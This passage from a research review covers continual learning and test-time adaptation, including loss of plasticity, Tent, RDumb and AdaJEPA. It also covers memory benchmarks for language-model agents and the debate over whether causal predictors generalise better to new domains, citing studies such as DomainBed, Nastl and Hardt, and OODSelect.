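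Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, tested reuse more realistically. They collected 958 adapters that users had published for one language model and tried to adapt the model to 62 tasks with 100 labelled examples each. Their method selected 30 adapters for each task and used the examples to set each adapter's weight in different parts of the model.

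| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 46.7% |
| 30 published adapters | 65.2% |
| New adapter, trained on the same 100 examples | 65.7% |
| New adapter and 30 published ones | 67.5% |
| New adapter and 30 with random values | 67.2% |

Reusing published adapters was much better than no adaptation, but no better than learning from scratch with the same examples. Adding published adapters to a new one gave a small gain, but random numbers in their place gave almost the same gain, so it probably did not come from what the adapters had learned. Performance did improve when Liu and colleagues used adapters they had trained on the other 61 tasks, but the advantage disappeared as they removed the most relevant ones. This suggests that a module has to match the new task closely to be useful.

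### No clear demonstration on natural data

Nobody appears to have shown on natural data that a causal model relearns faster because a change affected only a few mechanisms. Bengio, Le Priol, Scherrer and their colleagues all used synthetic data to compare causal models. The experiments with new languages and with published adapters used natural data, but their modules corresponded to languages and tasks, not causal mechanisms. Kostin and colleagues' procedure needed few labelled cases in the light tunnel, but it used them to choose among already trained predictors, not to relearn part of a model.

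A direct test could use a hospital's data from before and after a documented change, such as a new scanner. Researchers would train two models of the same size on the earlier data, one with a separate module for each mechanism and one without modules, then compare their accuracy after updating each on 10, 100 and 1,000 new labelled cases. They would also need to test a model with equally few connections but the wrong causal directions, because such models adapted almost as fast as the causal one in Scherrer and colleagues' simulations.

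## Experiments with constructed sequences of data

The comparisons of causal models measured how fast a model recovers from a single change. A model in use goes through many changes in a row, and the harm from repeated updating may appear only after thousands of updates. Few real records are that long, so researchers build artificial streams of data. They decide what changes and when, supply any labels immediately, and can compare a model trained on the whole stream with a newly initialized copy trained only on the latest part.

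Researchers make some sequences by splitting the classes of an image collection into a series of tasks, or by shuffling the pixels differently for each task, as in the tests of elastic weight consolidation (EWC). They make others by adding blur, noise or fog to photographs and varying the corruption over time. Some experiments test *agents*, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a file system or an email program. Researchers give the agent many tasks in sequence and let it keep its files and notes from one task to the next.

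An invented example shows how the usual scores work. A network learns three equally hard tasks in turn. After each task, researchers test it on every task it has trained on so far.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning task 1 | 90% | | |
| After learning task 2 | 80% | 88% | |
| After learning task 3 | 70% | 82% | 84% |
| Fresh network trained on that task alone | 90% | 90% | 90% |

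*Forgetting* is the decline in score within a column, which is 20 points for task 1 and 6 for task 2. The first score on each task shows a loss of *plasticity*, falling from 90% to 84% although a fresh network always reaches 90%. The *gain* from experience is the first score on a task minus the fresh network's score on it. It is −6 points on task 3, and would be positive if the earlier tasks had taught the network something useful. A low forgetting score means little by itself, because a network that never changed after task 1 would forget nothing.

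### Networks that gradually stop learning

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023; later version in *Nature*, 2024) measured the loss of plasticity over 2,000 tasks. Each task was to distinguish two classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classes were chosen at random, so later tasks were no harder on average. The network kept its weights from task to task, except in the final layer, which was reset for each task. Output weights left over from the previous task therefore could not cause a decline.

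Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, so the network's depth no longer gave it any advantage. The problem occurred with many architectures, optimisers and activation functions. Batch normalisation and dropout, two standard training aids, did not prevent it. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of stream but also keeps the final layer's weights.

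L2 regularisation, which pulls all weights towards zero, substantially reduced the loss of plasticity, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights. Dohare's own remedy, *continual backpropagation*, estimates how much each hidden unit contributes to the next layer. After every example, it gives new random incoming weights to a small fraction of the units that contribute least. It sets their outgoing weights to zero so that the replacement does not disturb the network's predictions. The idea is that a new network learns easily because it has many varied random units, and that training reduces this variety. With continual backpropagation, plasticity appeared to last indefinitely.

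These scores cover only the current task, so they don't measure how much the network remembered. If each task corresponded to a weekly update, a hospital would need 38 years to reach the 2,000th task. The problem is therefore more urgent for a system that trains continuously than for one that its developers refit every month.

### Adapting without labels

Continual backpropagation needs a label for every example, but labels often arrive late or never. *Test-time adaptation* methods update a model using only the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. The best-known is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in 2021. It changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale each feature x inside the network to

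γ·(x − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are numbers learned in training. Tent recomputes μ and σ from each new batch of inputs. It then adjusts γ and β by gradient descent to reduce the *entropy* of the predictions, −Σ p·log p, which is low when the model is confident.

Suppose a feature had mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in training, and fog reduces these to 3 and 1. Normalised with the old values, a reading of 4 becomes −0.5, slightly below average. With the new values it becomes +1, clearly above average, which is correct for foggy images. Tent then makes the model more confident by lowering the entropy of its predictions. A 70:30 prediction between two classes has an entropy of 0.61 and a 90:10 prediction has 0.33, so Tent moves the model towards the second.

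Minimizing entropy works if the model's leading guess is usually right, but Tent includes no test of whether it is. Entropy is also zero if the model puts every image in the same class with complete certainty, and long adaptation can lead to this result. Recomputing the mean can also remove real evidence, for example when a batch of X-rays contains unusually many pneumonia patients.

### Long streams and periodic resets

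Early tests of adaptation methods used one fixed corruption at a time. In *RDumb* (2023), Press and colleagues built a benchmark called CCC, in which the type and severity of corruption keep changing over a stream of 7.5 million images. All but one of the leading methods they tested eventually did worse than the original, unadapted model. These included some methods designed to prevent such a collapse.

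The paper's own method, also called RDumb, is very simple. It adapts the model with ETA, a relative of Tent that skips images on which the model is too uncertain, and returns to the original weights at fixed intervals. It matched or beat the earlier methods on every benchmark tested. In one comparison it scored 33.1%, against 29.9% for EATA, which is ETA with an added penalty, similar to EWC's, for moving away from the original weights.

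A reset sets ETA back only briefly because ETA adapts quickly. On the four kinds of noise that Press and colleagues set aside for choosing settings, it reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates. With a reset every 1,000 updates, it would be catching up for only about a fifth of the time. EATA's penalty, by contrast, slows adaptation throughout.

Later papers found weaknesses in fixed resets. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply after each reset, and points out that the best interval between resets differs between streams. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) introduces PeTTA, a method that had lower error than resetting when the same corruptions kept returning, even when the resets came exactly at the boundaries between corruptions. That comparison combined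 resets with an adaptation method other than ETA, so it does not test the original RDumb.

*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when the entropy or distribution of its predictions suggests that adaptation has become harmful, whereas RDumb resets it on a fixed schedule. On the medium-difficulty version of CCC, this raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points over RDumb. The gain was consistent across nine runs, but each run covered one million images, less than a seventh of the full stream. Two and a half years after Press and colleagues introduced RDumb and CCC, their simple baseline was still only slightly less accurate than the newer method on this test.

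### A world model that corrects itself while planning

Tent has to treat confidence as a sign of success. A system that acts can get a better signal, because it can compare what it predicted with what happened. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, used this signal at New York University to correct a *world model*, a model that predicts what an agent will observe after an action. An encoder turns the current image into a code z, and a predictor f estimates the next code from z and the action a. The agent then repeats four steps:

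1. Search for a sequence of actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal.
2. Carry out only the first part of the sequence.
3. Encode the new image and take one gradient step to reduce the prediction error, ‖f(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖², on the five most recent transitions.
4. Plan again with the updated model.

By default, only the last layers of the encoder and the predictor change. In the researchers' timing tests, this added at most 0.03 seconds to each round of planning.

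In one set of tests, a simulated agent had to reach a goal in a maze. The table shows the agent's success rates with one of the two planning algorithms.

| Maze | No adaptation | Last layers adapted | Predictor's first layer and encoder's last layer adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 82.7% | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Agent has a fifth of the mass | 77.3% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Motion dies away faster | 77.3% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
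| New layouts | 53.3% | 66.0% | 78.7% |

Each figure is an average over 150 episodes, and the standard deviation between repetitions was as high as 10 points, so only the improvement on new layouts is clearly larger than the noise. The choice of which layers to adapt made a large difference on new layouts, and a developer would need some results from the new environment to make it.

In a second task, the agent pushed blocks into position. Adaptation nearly doubled the success rate on shapes that were absent from training. After only 1,000 training sequences with one shape, it raised success on that shape from 28.1% to 60.8%, while a frozen model trained on 16 times as many sequences reached 43.5%. Adaptation helped much less when the researchers coloured the block or the target marker red, probably because the model used colour to tell the two apart and a few corrections cannot supply a feature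 that the encoder never learned.

*The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), a newsletter from NYU's data science centre, describes AdaJEPA as a world model that keeps learning after training ends. What it learns lasts only for one episode. Each new episode starts from the same pretrained weights, so the model carries nothing over from one maze to the next and has no chance to forget or lose plasticity. In effect, Wang and colleagues combine a better error signal with very frequent resets.

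### Forgetting when language models learn a new task

Developers usually adapt a language model's weights through *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to imitate given answers, or *reinforcement learning*, which has the model produce its own answers and makes the successful ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods in language models and in models that control robots. When both methods reached similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities significantly better.

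They explain this by how far training moves the model's answers on the new task, measured by KL divergence. Suppose that a model gives a wrong answer A 50% of the time, a correct answer B 45% of the time and an equally correct answer C 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards B and C alike, and in the simplest case they rise to 90% and 10%. The divergence from the old model,

Σ p_new·log(p_new/p_old),

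is then log 2, or 0.69. If a supervised dataset happens to contain only answer C, training moves the model towards C every time, and the divergence approaches log 20, or 3.0. Both models are always right on the new task, but the second has moved much further.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance determined how much models forgot, and they give a theoretical argument for why reinforcement learning tends to find the nearest solution. Measuring the distance requires only data from the new task, so a developer could monitor it without keeping any of the old training data, which replay would need.

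Staying close to the old model is a disadvantage when the correct answer is new. If a hospital starts to use a drug whose name the model never produces, reinforcement learning has no correct answer to reward, and someone has to supply examples. The comparison measures how well the two methods preserve old abilities, so it does not show that either is more accurate on data that have since changed.

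### Learning through notes instead of weights

A language-model agent can also learn without changing its weights. The software around the model, called a *harness*, saves conversations, files or notes and puts some of them into the model's input for later tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes a learner as a pair (θ, s), where θ is the weights and s is everything stored outside them. An update can change θ, s or both.

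Notes take effect at once, people can read and delete them, and they don't overwrite the model's other abilities. But they help only if the agent finds the right ones and applies them. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) tested agents on sequences of tasks and found that old and new experiences compete for the limited space in the model's input. So the conflict between keeping old knowledge and learning new things arises again when the agent chooses which notes to retrieve.

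*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents benefit from experience in six areas, including software repair, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names and inconsistent price formats. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of these queries it leaves unused. An agent that remembers the layout needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of the agent's notes become wrong.

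Each system runs once with its memory and once with a reset before every question. The normalised gain is

(score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

If the scores are 0.55 and 0.40 and the maximum is 1, the gain is (0.55 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 25%. This keeps a strong model's existing ability from counting as gain.

| Memory | Model | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
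|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Code, one continuous session | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Mem0, automatic retrieval of notes | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $50 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| ACE, a playbook updated after each question | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |

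Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. The margins of error support this for ACE but not for Mem0, which did as well as the full history when both used the same model. On Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, where the figures differ slightly, Mem0 scores 22.4% and the full history 18.9%.

The researchers also measured the gain on the first question after a change, when the agent has only older experience, separately from the gain on later questions. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on the first question, so their improvement came from repeated exposure to the current conditions. Agents often held on to early mistakes despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

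### Newer models and longer sessions

In November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard had no model newer than Opus 4.7, although the same site listed Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on other tests. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested models somewhat newer than Opus 4.7, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi K3. The agents built machine-learning models for series of related datasets, usually with 30 minutes for each dataset. One copy of the agent kept its session and files throughout a series, while the other started afresh for every dataset.

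A quarter of the way through the time limit, the best solutions of agents that kept their experience scored on average 24 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than those of agents without it. At the deadline the difference was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still doing better with experience. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol finished slightly worse with it, by 0.9 and 0.8 points. Most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. The joint learner showed a similar pattern on the photographs from 2004 to 2014, where remembered data mainly shortened the time needed to learn each task.

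Qin and colleagues also gave agents either notes from relevant earlier tasks, shuffled notes or no notes. Relevant notes changed the first solution and the search that followed but did not consistently improve the final result.

*Continual Learning Exam* covers 120 professional jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. Opus 5, the best of 11 models, passed only 47.7% of the assignments, even with feedback and a second attempt. These results measure difficulty more than learning, because the paper did not compare these agents with agents whose memory was wiped between jobs. The choice of harness also affected the results. With the same six models, one harness averaged 28.2% and another 16.8%, though this difference may also have causes other than memory.

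All these benchmarks give the agent something to learn from earlier tasks. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) instead ran up to 40 ordinary tasks from existing benchmarks in one session. Some were errands on a simulated smartphone, and others were repairs to a software project. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed on average within 1.7 points of their scores on isolated tasks, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. All three used fewer output tokens, by up to 60%, because they reused earlier scripts and knowledge of the project.

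Reusing scripts also repeated their hidden assumptions. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, and later tasks ran the same script. Across the three models, runs with fixed limits like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had every record. The tasks in the two groups may have differed, so the limits may not explain the whole gap. On the software project, all three models became less accurate when given room for five times as much history, which suggests that losing old notes was not the main problem.

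Changing the weights can teach an agent to use its notes better. Froger and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, on tasks that continued a long earlier session. They rewarded it both for solving the current task and for the results of later ones. On the software repairs, which were not part of its training, working in one long session lowered this model's score by 6.0 points, compared with 21.9 points for a version trained on the same kind of data one task at a time. The model trained on continued sessions also ran more tests of its own work, 2.7 per task compared with about 1.1 for the other version.

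### From artificial streams to future data

The benefit a benchmark measures depends heavily on how researchers choose its tasks. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, compared streams in which later tasks deliberately reuse earlier solutions, evidence or workflows with streams that don't guarantee any reuse. Better memory designs clearly outperformed worse ones on the first kind of stream but barely did on the second, where gains were often small and memory sometimes made agents less accurate. *ContinualSkillBench*, which orders its tasks to create opportunities for reuse, reports that working through them in sequence generally helps, by amounts that vary widely between models and subjects. A high gain on such a stream is good evidence that an agent can exploit reuse, but predicting its accuracy next year also requires knowing how much of next year's work will repeat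 this year's.

The type of change matters as much as the amount of reuse. In one task from *Continual Learning Bench*, the agent maps radio transmitters from a series of 90 scans. The set of transmitters is fixed, but the scans reveal it gradually, so new ones seem to appear over time. An agent that never discards a note does best. In the database task, an agent that keeps every note is left with names of tables that no longer exist. Averaging the two tasks gives a single ranking of memory systems, which would change if the benchmark contained a different mix of the two kinds of change.

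Artificial streams also tend to deliver feedback immediately. An agent that queries the database sees the result within seconds, whereas a hospital may wait weeks for an outcome. A method that ranks first when it can learn from each error immediately may lose that lead when errors become known only after conditions have changed again.

Resets succeed on corrupted photographs because of a similar choice. The blur and noise vary, but the underlying photographs and their correct labels stay the same, so the original model remains a good starting point throughout. If the data instead moved steadily away from the training data, as medical data might when a disease and its treatment change over many years, each reset would return the model to a state that was increasingly out of date.

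## Tests on natural differences between places and populations

In tests on data from different hospitals, regions and populations, causal methods have rarely beaten ordinary training, and researchers disagree about whether the methods or the tests are at fault.

### Two benchmarks and a strong baseline

DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in 2020, compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets. Two of the datasets contain altered images of handwritten digits, and the others contain more natural differences. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. A model trains on three of these styles and has to recognise the objects in the fourth. Terra Incognita contains pictures of wild animals from automatic cameras at four locations.

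Earlier papers had used different networks and different ways of choosing settings, so nobody could compare their scores fairly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and they tried three rules:

- choose the settings with the highest accuracy on fresh data from the training domains
- leave out each training domain in turn and choose the settings that do best on the omitted one
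- choose the settings with the highest accuracy in the test domain, which only a researcher who already has its labels can do

With careful tuning, ordinary training matched or beat the special methods on all the datasets. Its average also exceeded that of the best published competitor for each dataset. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes that the earlier gains came mostly from inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms.

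WILDS, which Koh and colleagues released in 2021, has ten datasets from real applications. In one, a model learns to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another. In a second, it has to recognise toxic online comments that mention different demographic groups. Even methods that do very well on synthetic tasks were much less accurate out of domain than in domain. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, cite several studies suggesting that no special method consistently beats ordinary training on either benchmark.

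One reason may be the kind of shift. *OoD-Bench* (2022) distinguishes two kinds. In *diversity shift*, the new domain looks different, as when a model trained on photographs is given sketches. In *correlation shift*, a familiar feature has a new relation to the label, as colour does in Colored MNIST. Invariance penalties target correlation shift, but most of the research had used datasets dominated by diversity shift.

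Another reason may be that some spurious features are easier for an algorithm to detect than others. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) points out that colour is a simple signal that changes strongly between domains, whereas the shifts in DomainBed are subtle and spread over many features. Even on Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) had only a small advantage in the paper's tests, and the advantage shrank with more data. With 500 training images, IRM reached 72% accuracy in the test domain, compared with 69% for ordinary training. With 2,000 images, they reached 91% and 90%, close to the 93% of a model that saw only greyscale images.

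### Accuracy on the line

If special methods rarely help, a developer might try to make the model as accurate as possible on data like the training data. A pattern called *accuracy on the line* seems to support this approach. When researchers train many different models on the same data and plot each model's in-domain accuracy against its out-of-domain accuracy, the points lie close to a rising line on many benchmarks. A model that is more accurate in-domain is therefore usually more accurate out-of-domain too.

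The line is straightest after a transformation, Φ⁻¹, that expresses accuracy in standard deviations of a Gaussian. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2. Accuracy on the line then means that

|Φ⁻¹(in-domain accuracy) − a·Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain accuracy)| ≤ ε

for every model, with a positive slope a and a small tolerance ε. If a = 2 and ε is almost zero, a model with 84% in-domain accuracy has 69% elsewhere, and one with 98% has 84%. Both lose about 15 points, so accuracy on the line does not mean that the shift is harmless. It means that the ranking of the models survives.

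Many researchers concluded that harmful spurious features are uncommon in practice. A model that relied on such a feature would gain accuracy in training domains and lose it elsewhere, which would pull the points away from a rising line. But Salaudeen and colleagues note that Teney and colleagues tried a more diverse set of models in 2023 and found other patterns in some real datasets, including negative correlations.

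### Sixteen predictions about people

DomainBed tests algorithms on images, where nobody can list the causes of a label. Tables of named variables allow a more direct test. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt studied 16 yes-or-no predictions about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the variables for each task.

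A variable counted as *causal* only if it almost certainly influences the target and it is hard to argue that the target influences it. A wider set, *arguably causal*, added variables that plausibly influence the target and variables that both influence the target and are influenced by it. In five tasks, some variables could also be identified as *anti-causal*, meaning they are effects of the target.

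In the diabetes task, for example, the domains are groups of people of different races. Education, past smoking, sex and marital status counted as causal. Obesity was only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also increase weight. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal, and so was health insurance, because the cost of treatment gives people with diabetes a reason to get insured.

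| Task | All variables | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Food stamps | 28 | 25 | 12 | none |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

Nastl and Hardt trained tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for robustness on each set of variables, about 42,000 models in all. They chose each method's settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains.

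In all 16 tasks, models that used every variable had the highest accuracy both in and out of domain, up to the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal set came next, and those that used the causal set came last. Causal variables did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less from the old domain to the new one when models used all variables. It fell less with the causal set only in predicting death in hospital, where the causal models simply predicted the more common outcome.

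The range of accuracies varied greatly between tasks. For diabetes, the plotted out-of-domain accuracies, including that of a constant prediction, lie between roughly 82.5% and 83.5%, so the choice of variables could not have made much difference. For income, they range from about 60% to 80%. A count of 16 wins out of 16 gives both tasks the same weight despite this difference.

The strictly causal sets were also very small. In seven tasks, models restricted to them did little more than predict the majority outcome, and comparing 5 variables with 7,491 tests the amount of information more than whether the variables are causes. The arguably causal set allows a fairer comparison. In 15 tasks, its drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the full set, so removing the variables that clearly aren't causes did not measurably improve stability.

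Models that used only effects of the target predicted about as well as a constant in the training domains, and in two of five tasks they did extremely badly in other domains. But adding these effects to the causal or arguably causal variables improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks. A symptom, for example, can predict poorly by itself but still add information when the patient's age and habits are known.

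Algorithms that search for causal structure did not change the result. Eight tasks had enough training domains for IRM, risk extrapolation (REx) and three related methods, but none of these methods improved on standard models trained with the arguably causal variables. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which keeps only inputs that pass a test of invariance, returned causes in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which infers causal links from patterns of statistical independence, returned causes in four of 14. For unemployment, it returned a person's occupation and the number of weeks worked in the past year, though the weeks worked are surely a result of unemployment, not a cause.

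Nastl and Hardt then trained another 468,000 models to check whether mistakes in how they had sorted the variables could explain the result. They removed or added single variables and tried 500 random subsets for each task. The only subsets that clearly beat the full set were in the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. All of these subsets omitted one of the most obvious causes in the study, the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. Nastl and Hardt don't explain why these subsets did better.

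They offer a reason why using everything often works. If regions contain the same kinds of people and differ only by covariate shift, the best prediction for each kind is the same in every region. Modern methods often come close to this prediction on tables with few variables, which leaves a causal method little room to improve on them. They do not dispute the theorems about causal predictors, but they question how often real data satisfy the assumptions. They ask proponents to produce real datasets on which the methods succeed.

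### The causes that shifted

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that Nastl and Hardt did not check whether the relations they called causal were stable. Machlanski and colleagues re-examined three tasks with especially large differences between the causal and full sets: income, public health coverage and voting. Nastl and Hardt's appendix shows how much each variable's relation to the target changed between domains. Many of the variables that changed most were in the causal or arguably causal sets, such as place of birth and race for income, or age and difficulty seeing for public health coverage. Many non-causal variables changed little or not at all.

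A true causal mechanism with all its inputs recorded should not behave this way, so either the sorting was wrong or unrecorded variables confounded the relations. Machlanski and colleagues illustrate the alternative with simulated data,

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal variable and r stands for the others. In training, s = 1. When it stays at 1, the model with all variables wins. When it becomes −1, the model that uses x alone wins.

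The formula also shows how large the change has to be. If x and r are independent, the noise has variance 1 and b·r has variance V, the expected squared errors are

1 + (s − 1)²·V for all variables, and 1 + s²·V for x alone.

These are equal at s = 0.5. The causal model does better only if the other variables lose more than half their influence. Similarly, an effect in the scanner example had to lose two thirds of its strength. The simulation is an awkward illustration because it computes y from r, which strictly speaking makes r a cause whose mechanism changes.

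The reply explains the result well but gives developers little help, because measuring which relations changed requires labels from the new domain, and a developer who had those labels could retrain the model instead. It also agrees with Nastl and Hardt on the main point, that these datasets do not meet the assumptions of causal prediction.

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point to hidden confounding as a more specific cause. If an unrecorded variable U influences both the inputs and the target, and its distribution differs between places, then P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change together. P(X, Y | U) stays fixed, but no one can use it directly because U is missing from the data.

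Suppose, for example, that hospitals in regions with more exposure to an infection have more experience treating it, but nobody records that experience.

| Hospital | Average exposure | Average severity | Severity of a patient with exposure x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | x + 5 |
| B | 4 | 3 | x − 1 |
| C (new) | 2.5 | 4.5 | x + 2 |

Within every hospital, more exposure means a more severe illness. But pooling equally many patients from A and B, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in exposure at each, gives a line with slope −0.8. For a patient at C with exposure 3, it predicts 4.1 instead of 5. Adding the hospital's average exposure as an input solves the problem, because

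severity = x − 2·(hospital's average exposure) + 7

holds at all three. In their own simulation of this kind, Reddy and colleagues found that IRM and REx learned the wrong direction too, while summaries of each domain's inputs recovered the right one.

They prove that good predictions under such shifts require relations specific to each domain, and that variables carrying information about U help even if they are not causes. This would explain why using all variables works best, since a non-causal variable may partly stand in for the missing one. Estimating the average exposure at hospital C requires unlabelled data from a sample of its patients, so this remedy is closer to domain adaptation than to domain generalisation. It also assumes that the pattern across the old hospitals holds at the new one.

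### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, about the choice of datasets. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they argue that a test of robustness to spurious features must include a shift that makes relying on those features harmful. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for such a shift and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. Salaudeen had earlier described one such condition in words, in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*: in the new domain, the correlation between the non-causal feature and the label reverses, or the feature becomes much noisier relative to its signal.

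Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets they examined still showed accuracy on the line. A model can score well on these datasets while relying on spurious features, so we cannot tell from a high score whether it ignores them. The researchers recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a potentially dangerous problem with a model that researchers trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube may miss patients who have not yet been treated.

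Suppose a new hospital has 100 patients with a collapsed lung, 90 of whom have been treated with a chest tube. A model that relies on the tube finds 95% of the treated patients and 20% of the untreated ones, or about 88 patients. A model that relies on the lung itself finds 85% of both groups, or 85 patients. The first model scores higher on this test, although it misses eight of the ten untreated patients. If most patients at the next hospital are untreated, the second model will find more.

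The objection is a sound criticism of what the benchmarks can measure, but it does not show that harmful shifts are common. If researchers discard every dataset with accuracy on the line, they keep those in which ordinary training has a known weakness, and a method's success on those datasets does not predict how well it will work at the average new hospital. But the full set of public datasets is not a random sample of the places where people use models either, so how often accuracy on the line appears in it is weak evidence about those places.

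### Failures that the average hides

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for harmful shifts inside existing benchmarks. Their method, OODSelect, starts from a table that records which of hundreds or thousands of models classified each test image correctly. It then searches for a subset of images, of a given size, on which the models' out-of-domain accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their in-domain accuracy. The search gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. Models with higher in-domain accuracy may have lower accuracy on the resulting subset.

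| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset with a correlation below −0.3 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments, other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, objects from another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
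| Terra Incognita, new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation with in-domain accuracy was 0.86 on the whole test set and −0.60 on the selected 77% of images. Both can be true because a correlation shows whether accuracy tends to rise or fall, but not by how much. Suppose that when in-domain accuracy rises by 10 points, accuracy falls by 1 point on the selected images and rises by 10 points on the rest. Accuracy on the whole test set then rises by 0.23 × 10 − 0.77 × 1, or about 1.5 points.

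A search over so many possible subsets could find a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks. They measured the correlation on models not used to select the images. Random subsets kept the positive correlation of the full set, and the images that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected images are not merely difficult or mislabelled. The negative correlation weakened but remained when the selection and the test used entirely different families of networks.

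The selected X-rays also differed from the rest in recognisable ways, including the patients' sex and race and how often they had certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. Language models gave inconsistent results when used to describe subsets of natural photographs. Without a description of a subset, people can't tell whether a new patient belongs to it.

These checks used new models but the same images, so they do not show how new patients would divide into subsets. A negative correlation also does not show that a causal method would do better on the subset. The study does give reason to doubt that a positive correlation means spurious features do no harm. The subsets range from 6% of the sketches to 77% of the X-rays, so a developer has to check each application separately.

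### Noise and very large training sets

The correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy can also fail without any search for subsets. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) describes earlier work by Sanyal and colleagues, who showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative. To fit a wrong label, a model has to use something that distinguishes that example from similar ones, and this can be an irrelevant feature. The feature's influence may do little harm in-domain but more where the feature takes different values. More training data can then raise in-domain accuracy and lower it elsewhere.

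*Understanding Domain Generalization* gives a related reason to expect methods built for domain generalisation to help. According to its analysis, label noise makes ordinary training rely more on spurious features, and these methods resist the noise better. This resistance improved generalisation in synthetic experiments, but for standard benchmarks the paper reports no clear evidence of an advantage over ordinary training.

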